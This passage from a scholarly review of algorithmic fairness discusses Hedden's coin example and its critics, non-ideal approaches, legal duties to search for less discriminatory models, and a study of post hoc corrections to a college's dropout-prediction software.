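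But the sphere a decision belongs to does not settle which fairness criterion applies. Prison seems to belong with voting and security more than with jobs, yet Binns warns against requiring equal outcomes for men and women in prison decisions. If men reoffend more often, releasing men and women at equal rates could keep women in prison longer even though they are less dangerous. The suggestion is still useful because it gives designers a reason not to apply a criterion from hiring to policing without arguing for it.

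### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden tested the criteria more directly in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He asks which of eleven criteria a predictor must satisfy to be fair. By "unfair" he means unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. A single example of a fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary.

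In his example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is biased and has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels.

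| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
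| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The figures differ in every row, so the predictor violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The cause is infra-marginality. Most of the coins in room A have a probability of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. Unequal base rates, which cause the conflict in the 2016 theorems, are not the cause here, because ten of the twenty coins in each room land heads. Of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups holds, since in both rooms a score of r means a probability of r.

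Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. He claims that violating one of them never amounts to unfairness by itself, though he allows that it may be evidence of unfairness, for instance because it suggests that a model relies on race.

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends mainly on whether the predictor is fair. It uses the one relevant fact about each person, it ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Hedden answers the objection that a prediction about a coin is too trivial to be unfair by noting that we can attach prizes and penalties to the predictions. People in room B would then lose prizes through wrong predictions more often, but it is hard to see what they could complain about other than bad luck.

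### People and coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's predictor is fair but deny that much follows for machine learning. They compare his argument to finding that some red whales of one species are healthy. This would show that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, though being blue may still be necessary for health in another species.

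They distinguish predictions based on a person's own record from predictions based on other people's records. Someone can estimate a coin's bias by throwing it many times, and the estimate describes that coin alone. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about thousands of other defendants. Viganò and colleagues describe a car insurance company that can set a driver's premium using either a model based only on her own past driving or one based on data about many drivers, including people of her age and sex. They argue that the company needs a justification for using the second model, because it would not be treating her as an individual. The usual justification is that society benefits, but this may be insufficient unless wrong predictions burden different groups proportionately. A criterion such as equalized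 odds might express that condition.

They do not show that equalized odds is necessary for any real system. They argue only that Hedden has not ruled this out. They also answer Schauer only in part, because even if an insurer can generalise from one driver's past to her future, it remains disputed whether using other people's records is wrong.

A second version of the example in Hedden's article seems to avoid their objection. In this version, an algorithm predicts loan defaults from any set of features, each person's score equals their true probability of defaulting, and the borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random. The algorithm may have been trained on other people's loans. It can still violate the ten criteria, yet no one would say that it wronged anyone because of their room. The weak point is the assumption that the scores equal true probabilities, because no lender can check that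 a score is right for a particular borrower, whereas the chance printed on a coin is easy to check.

#### Random rooms and real groups

A bigger difference between the example and real life is that people are assigned to rooms at random. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects people's behaviour and the features a model can use. He thinks an example can leave these facts out to isolate the question.

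Others think it leaves out what makes the question moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes two such replies. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss for others. They give particular weight to cases where past injustice explains the difference. David Gray Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would distinguish them from neighbours who would default.

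Suppose that, in the coin example, an official with a grudge has spent years scratching the labels of everyone in room B, so that the predictor can read them only roughly and gives most people there a score near 0.5. The scores may still be calibrated and the best anyone could produce, yet people in room B now have a real complaint. Hedden would say that their complaint is against the official. Lazar and Stone would say that they also have a complaint against anyone who relies on the predictor and could have cleaned the labels.

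The disagreement matters less in practice than one might expect. Hedden writes that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is itself fair if using it harms a disadvantaged group. He compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. The best solution is to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, but if no government will do that, exempting them from the charge may be second best. A designer at a software company cannot change the tax code either. With Hedden's distinction, the designer can identify who is at fault for the harm, but still has a reason to reduce it.

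#### The exception for calibration

The coin example cannot count against calibration, because a score that states the true chance is calibrated by construction. Hedden therefore needs a separate argument for calibration. He argues that if a score of 0.7 meant different probabilities for two groups, people would apparently be treated differently because of their group.

Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among white people with that score, 80% have the outcome, as do 80% of Black people and 80% of each age group. The score is therefore calibrated by race and by age. But the figure is 67.5% for women with that score, 92.5% for men, and 70% for 20-year-old white women. A judge cannot work out from calibration by race which of these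 numbers applies to Emily.

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem and have discussed it since the nineteenth century. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong. Hu observes that the problem is hard to see in examples like Hedden's, where people have no features except the room they are in and the coin they hold.

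A defender of calibration could require it only for groups that matter socially, such as races and sexes. Benjamin Eva takes this approach with a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences between their base rates. The coins satisfy Eva's criterion, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. But the defender would then need a moral argument for which groups matter, and would have given up the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for every individual. Hu leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason, such as helping auditors find problems.

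*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* (Lippert-Rasmussen) gives another argument against the exception for calibration. In ordinary hiring, it argues, nobody thinks a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, and it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. If so, none of the eleven criteria is necessary for fairness. They could still be useful, just as a doctor can learn a lot from a fever even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an illness.

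### Just decisions in an unjust world

Political philosophers distinguish two ways of working out what justice requires. In ideal theory, they describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. In non-ideal theory, they start from a particular injustice and ask what causes it, what would reduce it and who is responsible for reducing it. Fazelpour and Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that most fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair state in which some rate is equal across groups, measure how far the model is from it, and adjust the model to bring it closer.

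Trying to close the gap between society and an ideal can lead to bad policies, because the same gap may have different causes. Anderson's example is race-blindness. If past discrimination has left some people worse off, ending every policy that considers race also ends the policies meant to help them. Yet doing so can seem to bring society closer to the ideal, because perhaps nobody would pay attention to race in a just society.

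Fazelpour and Lipton give an example from graduate admissions in computer science. Some methods aim for demographic parity between men and women without using an applicant's sex when making the decision. Lipton and two co-authors had shown with real admissions data that such a method relies on whatever correlates with sex, such as an applicant's subfield. In an invented version of the example, 100 women and 200 men apply to study human-computer interaction or machine learning.

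| | Women admitted before | Men admitted before | Women admitted after | Men admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction (70 women and 30 men apply) | 7 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| Machine learning (30 women and 170 men apply) | 12 | 68 | 9 | 51 |
| Total | 19 | 71 | 30 | 60 |

Before the correction, the university admits 19% of the women and 35.5% of the men. Afterwards it admits 30% of each, which meets the ideal. But it now admits fewer women to machine learning, where women are scarcest, and three times as many men to human-computer interaction. Women who notice this have a reason to stay out of machine learning.

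Comparing groups can also miss an injustice. A judge who refuses parole to everyone without reading their files satisfies demographic parity, but the prisoners have a complaint that does not depend on how the judge treated anyone else. Joel Feinberg distinguished this non-comparative injustice from the comparative kind in 1974, and Fazelpour and Lipton find that nearly all the ideals in fair machine learning are comparative. Most criteria are also symmetrical. A gap in university places between white and Black students violates demographic parity, and so does one between white and East Asian students, although the histories behind the two gaps are very different.

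They also reinterpret the impossibility theorems. A lender or a court controls only its own predictions, while many other people and institutions shaped the data. The theorems show that one decision-maker cannot remove every disparity at once, but they do not imply that fairness is impossible. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, likewise treats the theorems as a conflict between mathematical definitions and proposes a "substantive" approach to fairness instead of a formal one.

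People who use the non-ideal approach need to know what caused a gap, how applicants will respond to a new rule, and how much of the responsibility belongs to them and how much to, say, the schools. Fazelpour and Lipton offer no procedure for finding this out and say that it will require human judgment for the foreseeable future. A university that has to admit students in spring may not have the answers by then. It also needs some ideal of justice to recognise an injustice. Anderson proposes treating ideals as hypotheses, which people should revise if acting on them fails to resolve the complaints that prompted them. On that view, the university could try demographic parity, but it would have to check what happened to women in machine learning and change course if necessary.

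### Unstated moral assumptions

Researchers who prove theorems state their mathematical assumptions, because the result may not hold without them. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, the computer scientist Cooper (2020) asks them to state their moral assumptions too, and examines two papers that did not.

The first, by Megha Srivastava and colleagues, surveyed people to find which mathematical definition best matched their idea of fairness in a given setting. The researchers described this as a study of what people think, but they also argued that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's views. Cooper replies that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. Americans have argued for decades about whether affirmative action is discrimination or a remedy for it. A survey average would hide that disagreement and might give little weight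 to the people a system affects most.

In the second paper, Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy arises because the recorded features of disadvantaged people are noisier measures of what matters, as when an exam score reflects ability less well for pupils from poor schools. They propose collecting more features about the disadvantaged group only, and they prove that this improves predictions for that group without changing anything for the privileged one. Cooper objects that collecting data is a form of surveillance, which already falls more heavily on groups such as Black Americans and Muslims. The proof is sound, but it does not measure the burden that the extra data collection places on the disadvantaged group.

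Cooper recommends varying moral assumptions the way careful researchers vary technical ones. Dutta and colleagues, for example, could have asked how much surveillance would be acceptable for a given gain in fairness, and whether a few good features would be enough.

Cooper's own argument would benefit from this test. Cooper says that collecting extra data for mortgages would almost certainly be unfair, though it might be more acceptable in health care. But a family rejected by a bank for lack of a credit history may be glad to send it a record of rent payments. If applicants can choose whether to provide the data, much of the objection disappears. Two papers are also too few to show how common the fault is, and Cooper describes the work as preliminary.

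### What the neglect cost

Computer scientists paid some attention to philosophy. Binns notes that Dwork and colleagues cited Rawls. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Classification*, now examines why anyone should object to differences between groups. If Hu is right, philosophers writing about calibration also overlooked a problem that their own discipline had discussed for more than a century.

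The clearest harm comes from calling the criteria "definitions of fairness", as many leading researchers did. If a criterion defines fairness, any model that satisfies it is fair by definition. Fazelpour and Lipton report that the hiring company pymetrics described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. They hold researchers partly responsible for making such claims possible. Anyone who had read Feinberg on complaints like the prisoner's, or Anderson on what equality is for, would have had reason to call the criteria tests or warning signs instead. It is less certain that this wording would have restrained a company selling its system.

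Researchers could not have learned which criterion to use by reading more philosophy, because philosophers disagree about whether sex-based insurance is wrong, whether calibration matters, and whether a predictor can be unfair apart from how it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the literature on algorithmic fairness has "a hole at its very center", because scholars, including philosophers, often do not explain what they think fairness requires.

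Philosophers disagree less about some practical cases than about the theory. The hospital's algorithm is wrong on the harm account, on Moreau's account and on the view that one should not compound an injustice. On accounts based on mental states, the designers were not at fault while they were unaware of the problem. But once researchers had shown the manufacturer that its tool was passing over sicker Black patients, leaving it unchanged would have been negligent, and therefore wrong on those accounts too.

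## What formal work adds, and ways of working together

The researchers who studied the hospital's algorithm could train new versions to predict a different outcome and count how many more Black patients would have qualified for extra care. They could not have done this with a committee of doctors. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), including the law professor Cass Sunstein, base the strongest defence of formal work on this difference. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, they argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when a company decides by algorithm, provided the law makes the company keep the right records.

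### Questions a hiring manager cannot answer

A manager accused of discrimination may lie, and even an honest manager may not know why they preferred one applicant. They can only guess how they would have treated the same person with another year of experience, let alone another sex. Statistics often cannot help either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, hardly any two applicants are similar enough to compare.

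Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an algorithmic decision involves two programs. The trainer learns from past cases and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. People choose the past cases, the features and the outcome to predict. Suppose a police department wants good officers and sets the trainer to predict arrests. The screener will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests, and may pass over people who would have got on well with the neighbourhood. To use the trainer, the department has to write down that it is selecting for arrests, a preference that could go unstated for years in a department that relies on interviews.

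An investigator who has both programs can test them without understanding the code. She can change one feature of an application and run the screener again, or retrain it to predict a different outcome. This lets her estimate how much of a gap comes from the department's choices and how much existed before anyone applied. However, changing only the entry for sex does not show how a woman's record would have looked had she been a man.

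Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on access to the algorithm and its training data. They want companies to store the data and every component of the algorithm, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as search engines and online advertising, retrain so often that nobody may be able to reconstruct the version that made a particular decision. Their argument therefore applies only where the law requires these safeguards, and most rejected applicants do not yet have that legal protection.

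Formal work can also quantify a trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of bail in New York, which estimated that if judges followed an algorithm's better predictions, the city could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

### Stating an aim exactly

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) make more modest claims in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They accept that computer scientists cannot remove injustice by themselves, but describe four ways computing can support broader reform.

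One use of formal work is to make people say exactly what they want. Suppose a city can give one subsidy to a family at risk of serious debt. Family A has a 90% chance of falling into debt, which the subsidy would lower to 85%. Family B has a 40% chance, which it would lower to 10%. If the city wants as few families as possible in debt, it should help family B. If it wants to protect the family at greatest risk, it should help family A. Officials could agree for years that they wanted to help families in need without noticing that they had different aims. Abebe and colleagues report research on income shocks in which these two aims sometimes put households in exactly the opposite order.

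Computer scientists can also point out what computers cannot do. The US immigration agency ICE planned an algorithm to assess whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of experts explained that no computational method could measure this reliably, and ICE later abandoned the plan. A court that knows the 2016 theorems on risk scores can likewise disbelieve any vendor who promises to satisfy every fairness criterion.

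The other two roles are diagnosing a problem, as *Gender Shades* did for face analysis, and drawing attention to an old problem through a new technology. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about how the United States treats poor people, but Abebe and colleagues think it attracted more readers because it described algorithms.

Each role carries a risk. A diagnostic measure can become a target, as the four-fifths rule did. Critics who complain that a tool is inaccurate may get a more accurate tool when they wanted no tool at all. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued, for example, that making face recognition work equally well on Black faces is a different project from stopping police surveillance.

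The psychometricians of the 1970s came to think that their formulas hid disagreements about values, whereas these authors say that formulas expose them. Both can be right, because the effect depends on who sees the formula. A city council that has to choose between two aims for its subsidy will argue about them. If a contractor makes the choice in code that the council never sees, the formula hides the disagreement better than vague language would.

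### Lessons for lawyers

Xiang and Raji, who corrected computer scientists' use of legal terms, also think lawyers can learn from computer scientists, first about measurement. Bias is in theory easier to measure in an algorithm than in a human organisation, but only with data on race or sex. They want computer scientists to explain to lawyers why the law should make such data easier to collect and share with outside auditors.

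Lawyers may need persuading that developers should use protected attributes when training a model. In *Fairness-aware machine learning*, Indrė Žliobaitė reports that the lawyers she had spoken to wanted developers to remove these attributes altogether. Her early work suggested that developers need them during training to work out how much of a gap between groups other factors justify, though the finished model should not use them.

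Because discrimination law is limited in scope, much of the bias that researchers have found in recommendations and advertising is legal. The findings are therefore more useful to legislators considering new protections than to anyone bringing a claim.

The last lesson is about causation. In 2019 the US housing department, HUD, proposed to shield housing providers from disparate impact claims if their algorithms used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes for them. The proposal was meant to apply a Supreme Court ruling that claimants must show a causal connection between a policy and a disparity. Xiang and Raji object that whether an algorithm uses such variables does not show whether it causes a disparity. A landlord's algorithm that rejects people with thin credit histories may exclude many more Black applicants, even if credit history is not a close substitute for race.

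### Who chooses the norm

Žliobaitė's paper proposes a division of labour in which social scientists help to define a fair allocation, lawyers say what the law requires, and computer scientists analyse how algorithms come to discriminate and guarantee that they will not. This spares engineers from making moral judgments they have no training for, and lawyers from having to learn optimisation.

Choosing a formula also means choosing a norm, as Žliobaitė's own plan illustrates. She writes that dozens of measures of fairness exist and that some contradict each other. Her first research task is to find scientific grounds for selecting among them. In her example, a program ranks every candidate of one nationality above every candidate of another, although the two groups are equally qualified, but the employer has room to interview everyone. A measure based on the employer's decisions detects no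 discrimination, while one based on the ranking detects the maximum. Žliobaitė prefers the measure based on the ranking, because the program may exclude people next time. Her preference is sensible, but it involves taking a position on whether someone can be at fault before anyone has lost an interview, a question her own scheme leaves to lawyers.

A division of labour can work if the norm is detailed enough. A lender whose regulator specifies the groups, the measure and the permitted gap can leave the rest to engineers. Discrimination law rarely provides such detail, and some judges deliberately avoid it. The alternative is for people from several fields to define the problem together before anyone picks a measure. Research on less discriminatory models is probably the best example of this.

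### The search for less discriminatory models

Many models can predict equally well and still treat people differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In an invented case, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay.

| | Model 1, men | Model 1, women | Model 2, men | Model 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
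| Approved, would default | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would default | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants. Both approve 80 people who repay and 20 who default, so the bank earns the same from either. They differ only in which applicants they misclassify. Model 1 wrongly approves men and wrongly refuses women.

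A claimant can win a disparate impact case by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative, such as Model 2. Claimants rarely find one, and with an algorithm they would need the company's data and the skill to build a rival model. Five authors, including computer scientists, a law professor and staff of the non-profit Upturn, wrote *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which proposes that the company should have to search. Developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one, so comparing the gaps between groups as well would add little work. The paper argues that a company cannot call its model necessary if it has not made a reasonable search.

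The paper finds some support for this in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would do the job with less racial impact. The 1978 Guidelines also expect an employer that validates a test to look for alternatives. But the 1991 statute requires the claimant to show an alternative, and the EEOC is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. The duty is therefore mostly a proposal, and getting it adopted federally is harder than it was in 2024.

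Some evidence suggests that such searches work outside the laboratory. The lending company Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, then tried different combinations of input features and training settings. According to the paper, this fairly limited search found models that performed about as well with less disparity. The paper also says that large reductions in disparity are not guaranteed. A very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows beforehand which changes will help, and a search costs money.

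#### A smaller gap on which data?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a court cannot identify a better model just by measuring its accuracy and the gap in approval rates between groups on existing data. Suppose a claimant has the lender's development data, which records who repaid, and a list of everyone who has applied since. The claimant proposes to approve only the people in the development data who repaid and everyone on the later list. This rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap on the second, but it is useless because it memorises who repaid in one and approves everyone in the other. A complex model can unintentionally do much the same.

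Developers guard against this by testing a model on held-out data, which they did not use to train it, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably project to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider, for instance, whether a claimant's complicated model would do as well on new applicants as the lender's simple one. The three computer scientists took the term "reasonable" from law because they had proved that a purely numerical definition would fail.

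The court must also decide which data to base the projection on. Two models may look equally good during development, and the lender may pick one at random. A year of applications may then show that the other would have had a smaller gap. The court should ignore the new applications if it wants to know whether the lender did anything wrong, since the lender could not have seen them, but it should use them if it wants to protect future applicants. Laufer and colleagues leave this conflict for the courts to settle.

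They also examine two excuses that a company might offer. One is that a smaller gap must reduce accuracy. The bank in the earlier example has 100 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 50 in group a and 20 in group b would repay. It approves 80% of the good payers and 20% of the defaulters, and its score is the difference between these rates, 0.60. A bank that knew who would repay could approve all 70 good payers and 30 of group b's defaulters. It would then select half of each group and score 1 − 30/130, or 0.77. The real bank could therefore in principle close its gap without lowering its score. But it may be unable to find a rule that does so, because it does not know who will repay.

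The other excuse is that finding the least discriminatory model would take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also prove that, with full information about the population, a company can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. The excuse therefore fails if the law requires only a model that nobody can significantly improve.

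Their experiments are less encouraging than the theory. They trained batches of up to 100 similar models, chose the one with the smallest gap on held-out data and tested it on new data. On Adult Income, this reduced the gap relative to the average model by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees but only about one point for random forests, whose accuracy improved slightly. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little initial disparity, no method reliably reduced the gap.

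The chosen model often did not have the smallest gap on the new data. With random forests on Adult Income, it did only 30% to 37% of the time, though the figure was 64% to 73% for the other two types of model. *The Legal Duty to Search* suggests using a company's rejected models as evidence against it, but even a company that searches honestly can often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap. If courts punish that, companies will search less or keep fewer records.

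#### When a company may stop

A search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, as financial firms have complained. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when to stop. The expected benefit of training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. A company should stop when this benefit falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of a one-point reduction in the gap.

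For example, if a company has trained 60 models by the same random procedure, the next has on average a 1 in 61 chance of being the best. If a new best model would typically bring a reduction of half a percentage point, the expected reduction from training one more is about 0.008 points. Suppose training a model costs $10 and the company values a one-point reduction at $1,000. Training another is then worthwhile only if the expected reduction is at least 0.01 points, so the company may stop. Real companies do not know these probabilities, and the main contribution of Hays and colleagues is a method for calculating a safe upper bound on the expected benefit as the search proceeds. A company could show this calculation to a court.

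Hays and colleagues tested the idea by training about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models of the same type, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point. The computing would have cost about $165. But they trained each model on a sample of 3,000 people, and lenders may have millions of records. They expect larger datasets to produce more uniform models, which would leave less to gain. The range between extremes also exaggerates the benefit, since a company starts from a typical model, not the worst one.

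Choosing the $1,000 in the example takes a moral and legal judgment, as does choosing the number k that Darlington asked colleges to choose in 1971. Regulators have not set the figure. HUD suggested in 2020 that a company need not accept an alternative with materially greater costs, and in 2023 that some extra cost did not justify rejecting one. Hays and colleagues note that one can also estimate how little a company valued a smaller gap from the point at which it stopped searching.

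But multiplicity also means that when equally good models disagree about an applicant, the result depends on which one the company happened to pick. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that if this happens more often to minority applicants, they carry an extra burden because they are less able to foresee the decision. Under Canadian law, it argues, this might count as discrimination that an employer has to justify. Finding a model that closes the gap between groups would not necessarily remove that burden.

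### The structural objection

Some critics would say that this effort improves the wrong thing. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 works from fields such as law, anthropology and feminist studies that criticise technical approaches to fairness. Many argue that a technical repair can distract people from the institution that uses the tool, or make that institution look more legitimate. For example, a fairer risk score does not end money bail or shorten prison sentences, and county officials who have just bought one may see less need to do either.

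The survey's best evidence is historical. In the 1970s, US civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers sorting people into risk classes. According to work by Rodrigo Ochigame that Weinberg describes, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter to avoid regulation. People then argued much more about whether insurers' predictions were accurate than about whether insurers should classify people this way at all. A company that publishes fairness metrics today could benefit in the same way.

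Weinberg included only works that present themselves as critiques, so the survey cannot show how often technical repairs have this effect. The objection also depends on whether a better alternative was realistic. A better score did harm if the county that bought it could have abolished money bail instead, but if abolition had no chance, the people released because of the score are better off. Weinberg discloses that the survey was funded by a programme of the US National Science Foundation and Amazon that aims to encourage acceptance of AI.

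A recent doctoral thesis shows how the field can adopt the word "structural" without taking up the objection that came with it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises earlier work for treating people as isolated data points, but uses "structure" to mean networks and rankings. One problem the thesis studies is a route planner that steers pedestrians away from a neighbourhood's shops. Ferrara's remedies are better statistical tests and better algorithms. These may well help the shopkeepers, but they don't address whether a court should be scoring defendants.

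### Corrections to a model that nobody can open

Public bodies often buy their models, and their contracts may forbid them to inspect or change them. They can then correct only the model's output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such corrections achieve. They used the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, which buys software to predict which students will not complete their programme. Advisers contact the students the software flags.

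The team could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type. They then treated it as closed and applied six published correction methods to its scores. They tested the results on 42,138 students whose records had not been used to build the replica. Some of the results for domestic and international students are below. A "missed" student is one who did not complete the programme although the model predicted success, so no adviser would have called.

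| | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Predicted to succeed: international | Missed: domestic | Missed: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two methods widened the gap they were supposed to close. Reject option changes the predictions for borderline students, in favour of the group marked as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation estimates how a student's prediction would change with a different group label. The team's versions of both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a far larger share of them than of other students. The methods raised that share further, and the students whose predictions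 changed dropped off the advisers' lists.

Group-balanced thresholds brought the two rates close together by flagging more than half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Another method cut the difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for almost everyone, and the share of struggling women the college would miss rose from 56% to 84%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the figures on the college's dashboard improve while students are no better off. The remaining methods changed little.

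The study covers one college and a replica, and the team adapted several methods to fit. The two corrections were misdirected because the team itself chose to identify the disadvantaged group by size. When they instead chose the group with the lower predicted success rate, reject option roughly halved the gap, from 16 points to under 9, although bias mitigation then changed nothing. McConvey and colleagues blame restrictions in vendors' contracts for leaving such errors undetected. That is only partly convincing, since the college could have seen from the scores alone that the model favoured international students. Nobody who knew the students had asked which of them needed help. The contract does explain why the college could not change the outcome being predicted, which is what worked for the hospital's algorithm.

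### Practices for authors, reviewers and teachers

Most of the useful advice for authors is about disclosure. Authors who propose or apply a criterion should state who makes the decision, what the recorded outcome stands for, and whose idea of fairness the formula expresses. Those who borrow a legal term should name the country and the statute, and give a date, because the law on affirmative action changed within a few years of several papers that described it.

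Authors should also report every fairness measure they calculated. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares publishing only the favourable ones to running many significance tests and reporting only the significant results. Choosing the metric before seeing the results, and recording the reason, makes such selective reporting harder. Authors who search among models should likewise keep the rejected models and report the gap on data they did not use to choose.

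Journals and conferences could send a paper that relies on law or sociology to one reviewer from that field, who would check only what the paper borrows from it. This would be much easier than finding reviewers who know both fields. Reviewers can also ask whether the setting needs a prediction at all, and be willing to accept a paper that concludes it does not.

Teachers can give students a case where the formula decides who gets help, such as the city's subsidy, and have them defend their choice to classmates playing the two families. Law students could do the same exercise with the trainer and the screener to learn which records to demand from a company.

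Organisations that buy models need different advice. For colleges, McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that disclose the training data, require regular audits and let the college have the model retrained. They also recommend giving students a say in how the college uses the model. They cite evidence that audit rights often fail because the systems are complicated and vendors do not cooperate.

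There is little evidence that any of this works. Microsoft and IBM reported more accurate face analysis after *Gender Shades*, the maker of the hospital's algorithm greatly reduced the algorithm's disparity, and Upstart's monitor found better models. In all three cases outsiders tested a working product, and only Upstart gave them access to its model. These are successes that people chose to write about. They do not show that papers with authors from several fields are better, or that students who take such a course build fairer systems. A conference could test the proposal for specialist reviewers by assigning them to a random half of the relevant papers and counting the legal errors in both halves.

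### The costs of cooperation

Cooperation takes time that many researchers do not have. The computer scientists whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed cut work with affected people first when a project ran short of time. The study of US tax audits needed economists, lawyers and government staff to measure a gap, whereas a researcher with a benchmark dataset can measure one in an afternoon. A doctoral student with three years of funding takes a risk by choosing a project like the tax audit study, unless the people who hire researchers give credit for the extra work.

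Superficial cooperation may be worse than none. An author can make a weak argument look well founded by adding a paragraph on Rawls or a citation to *Griggs*, and reviewers from the author's own field may not notice the weakness. Consulting an expert does not entirely solve this, because experts make mistakes too. Xiang and Raji stated the rule on less discriminatory alternatives backwards in a paper that corrected other people's legal errors.

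Scholars within the older fields also disagree with each other. A team that asks a philosopher whether calibration matters may get Hedden's answer or Hu's. If it asks whether it can legally use race to correct a model, one lawyer may cite Kim's narrow reading of *Ricci* and another may warn that the courts are moving against it. A team that consults only one adviser from a discipline will probably mistake one side of a dispute for the discipline's view. It would do better to ask each adviser to explain who disagrees with them and why, and then check whether the disagreement would change the system it is building.
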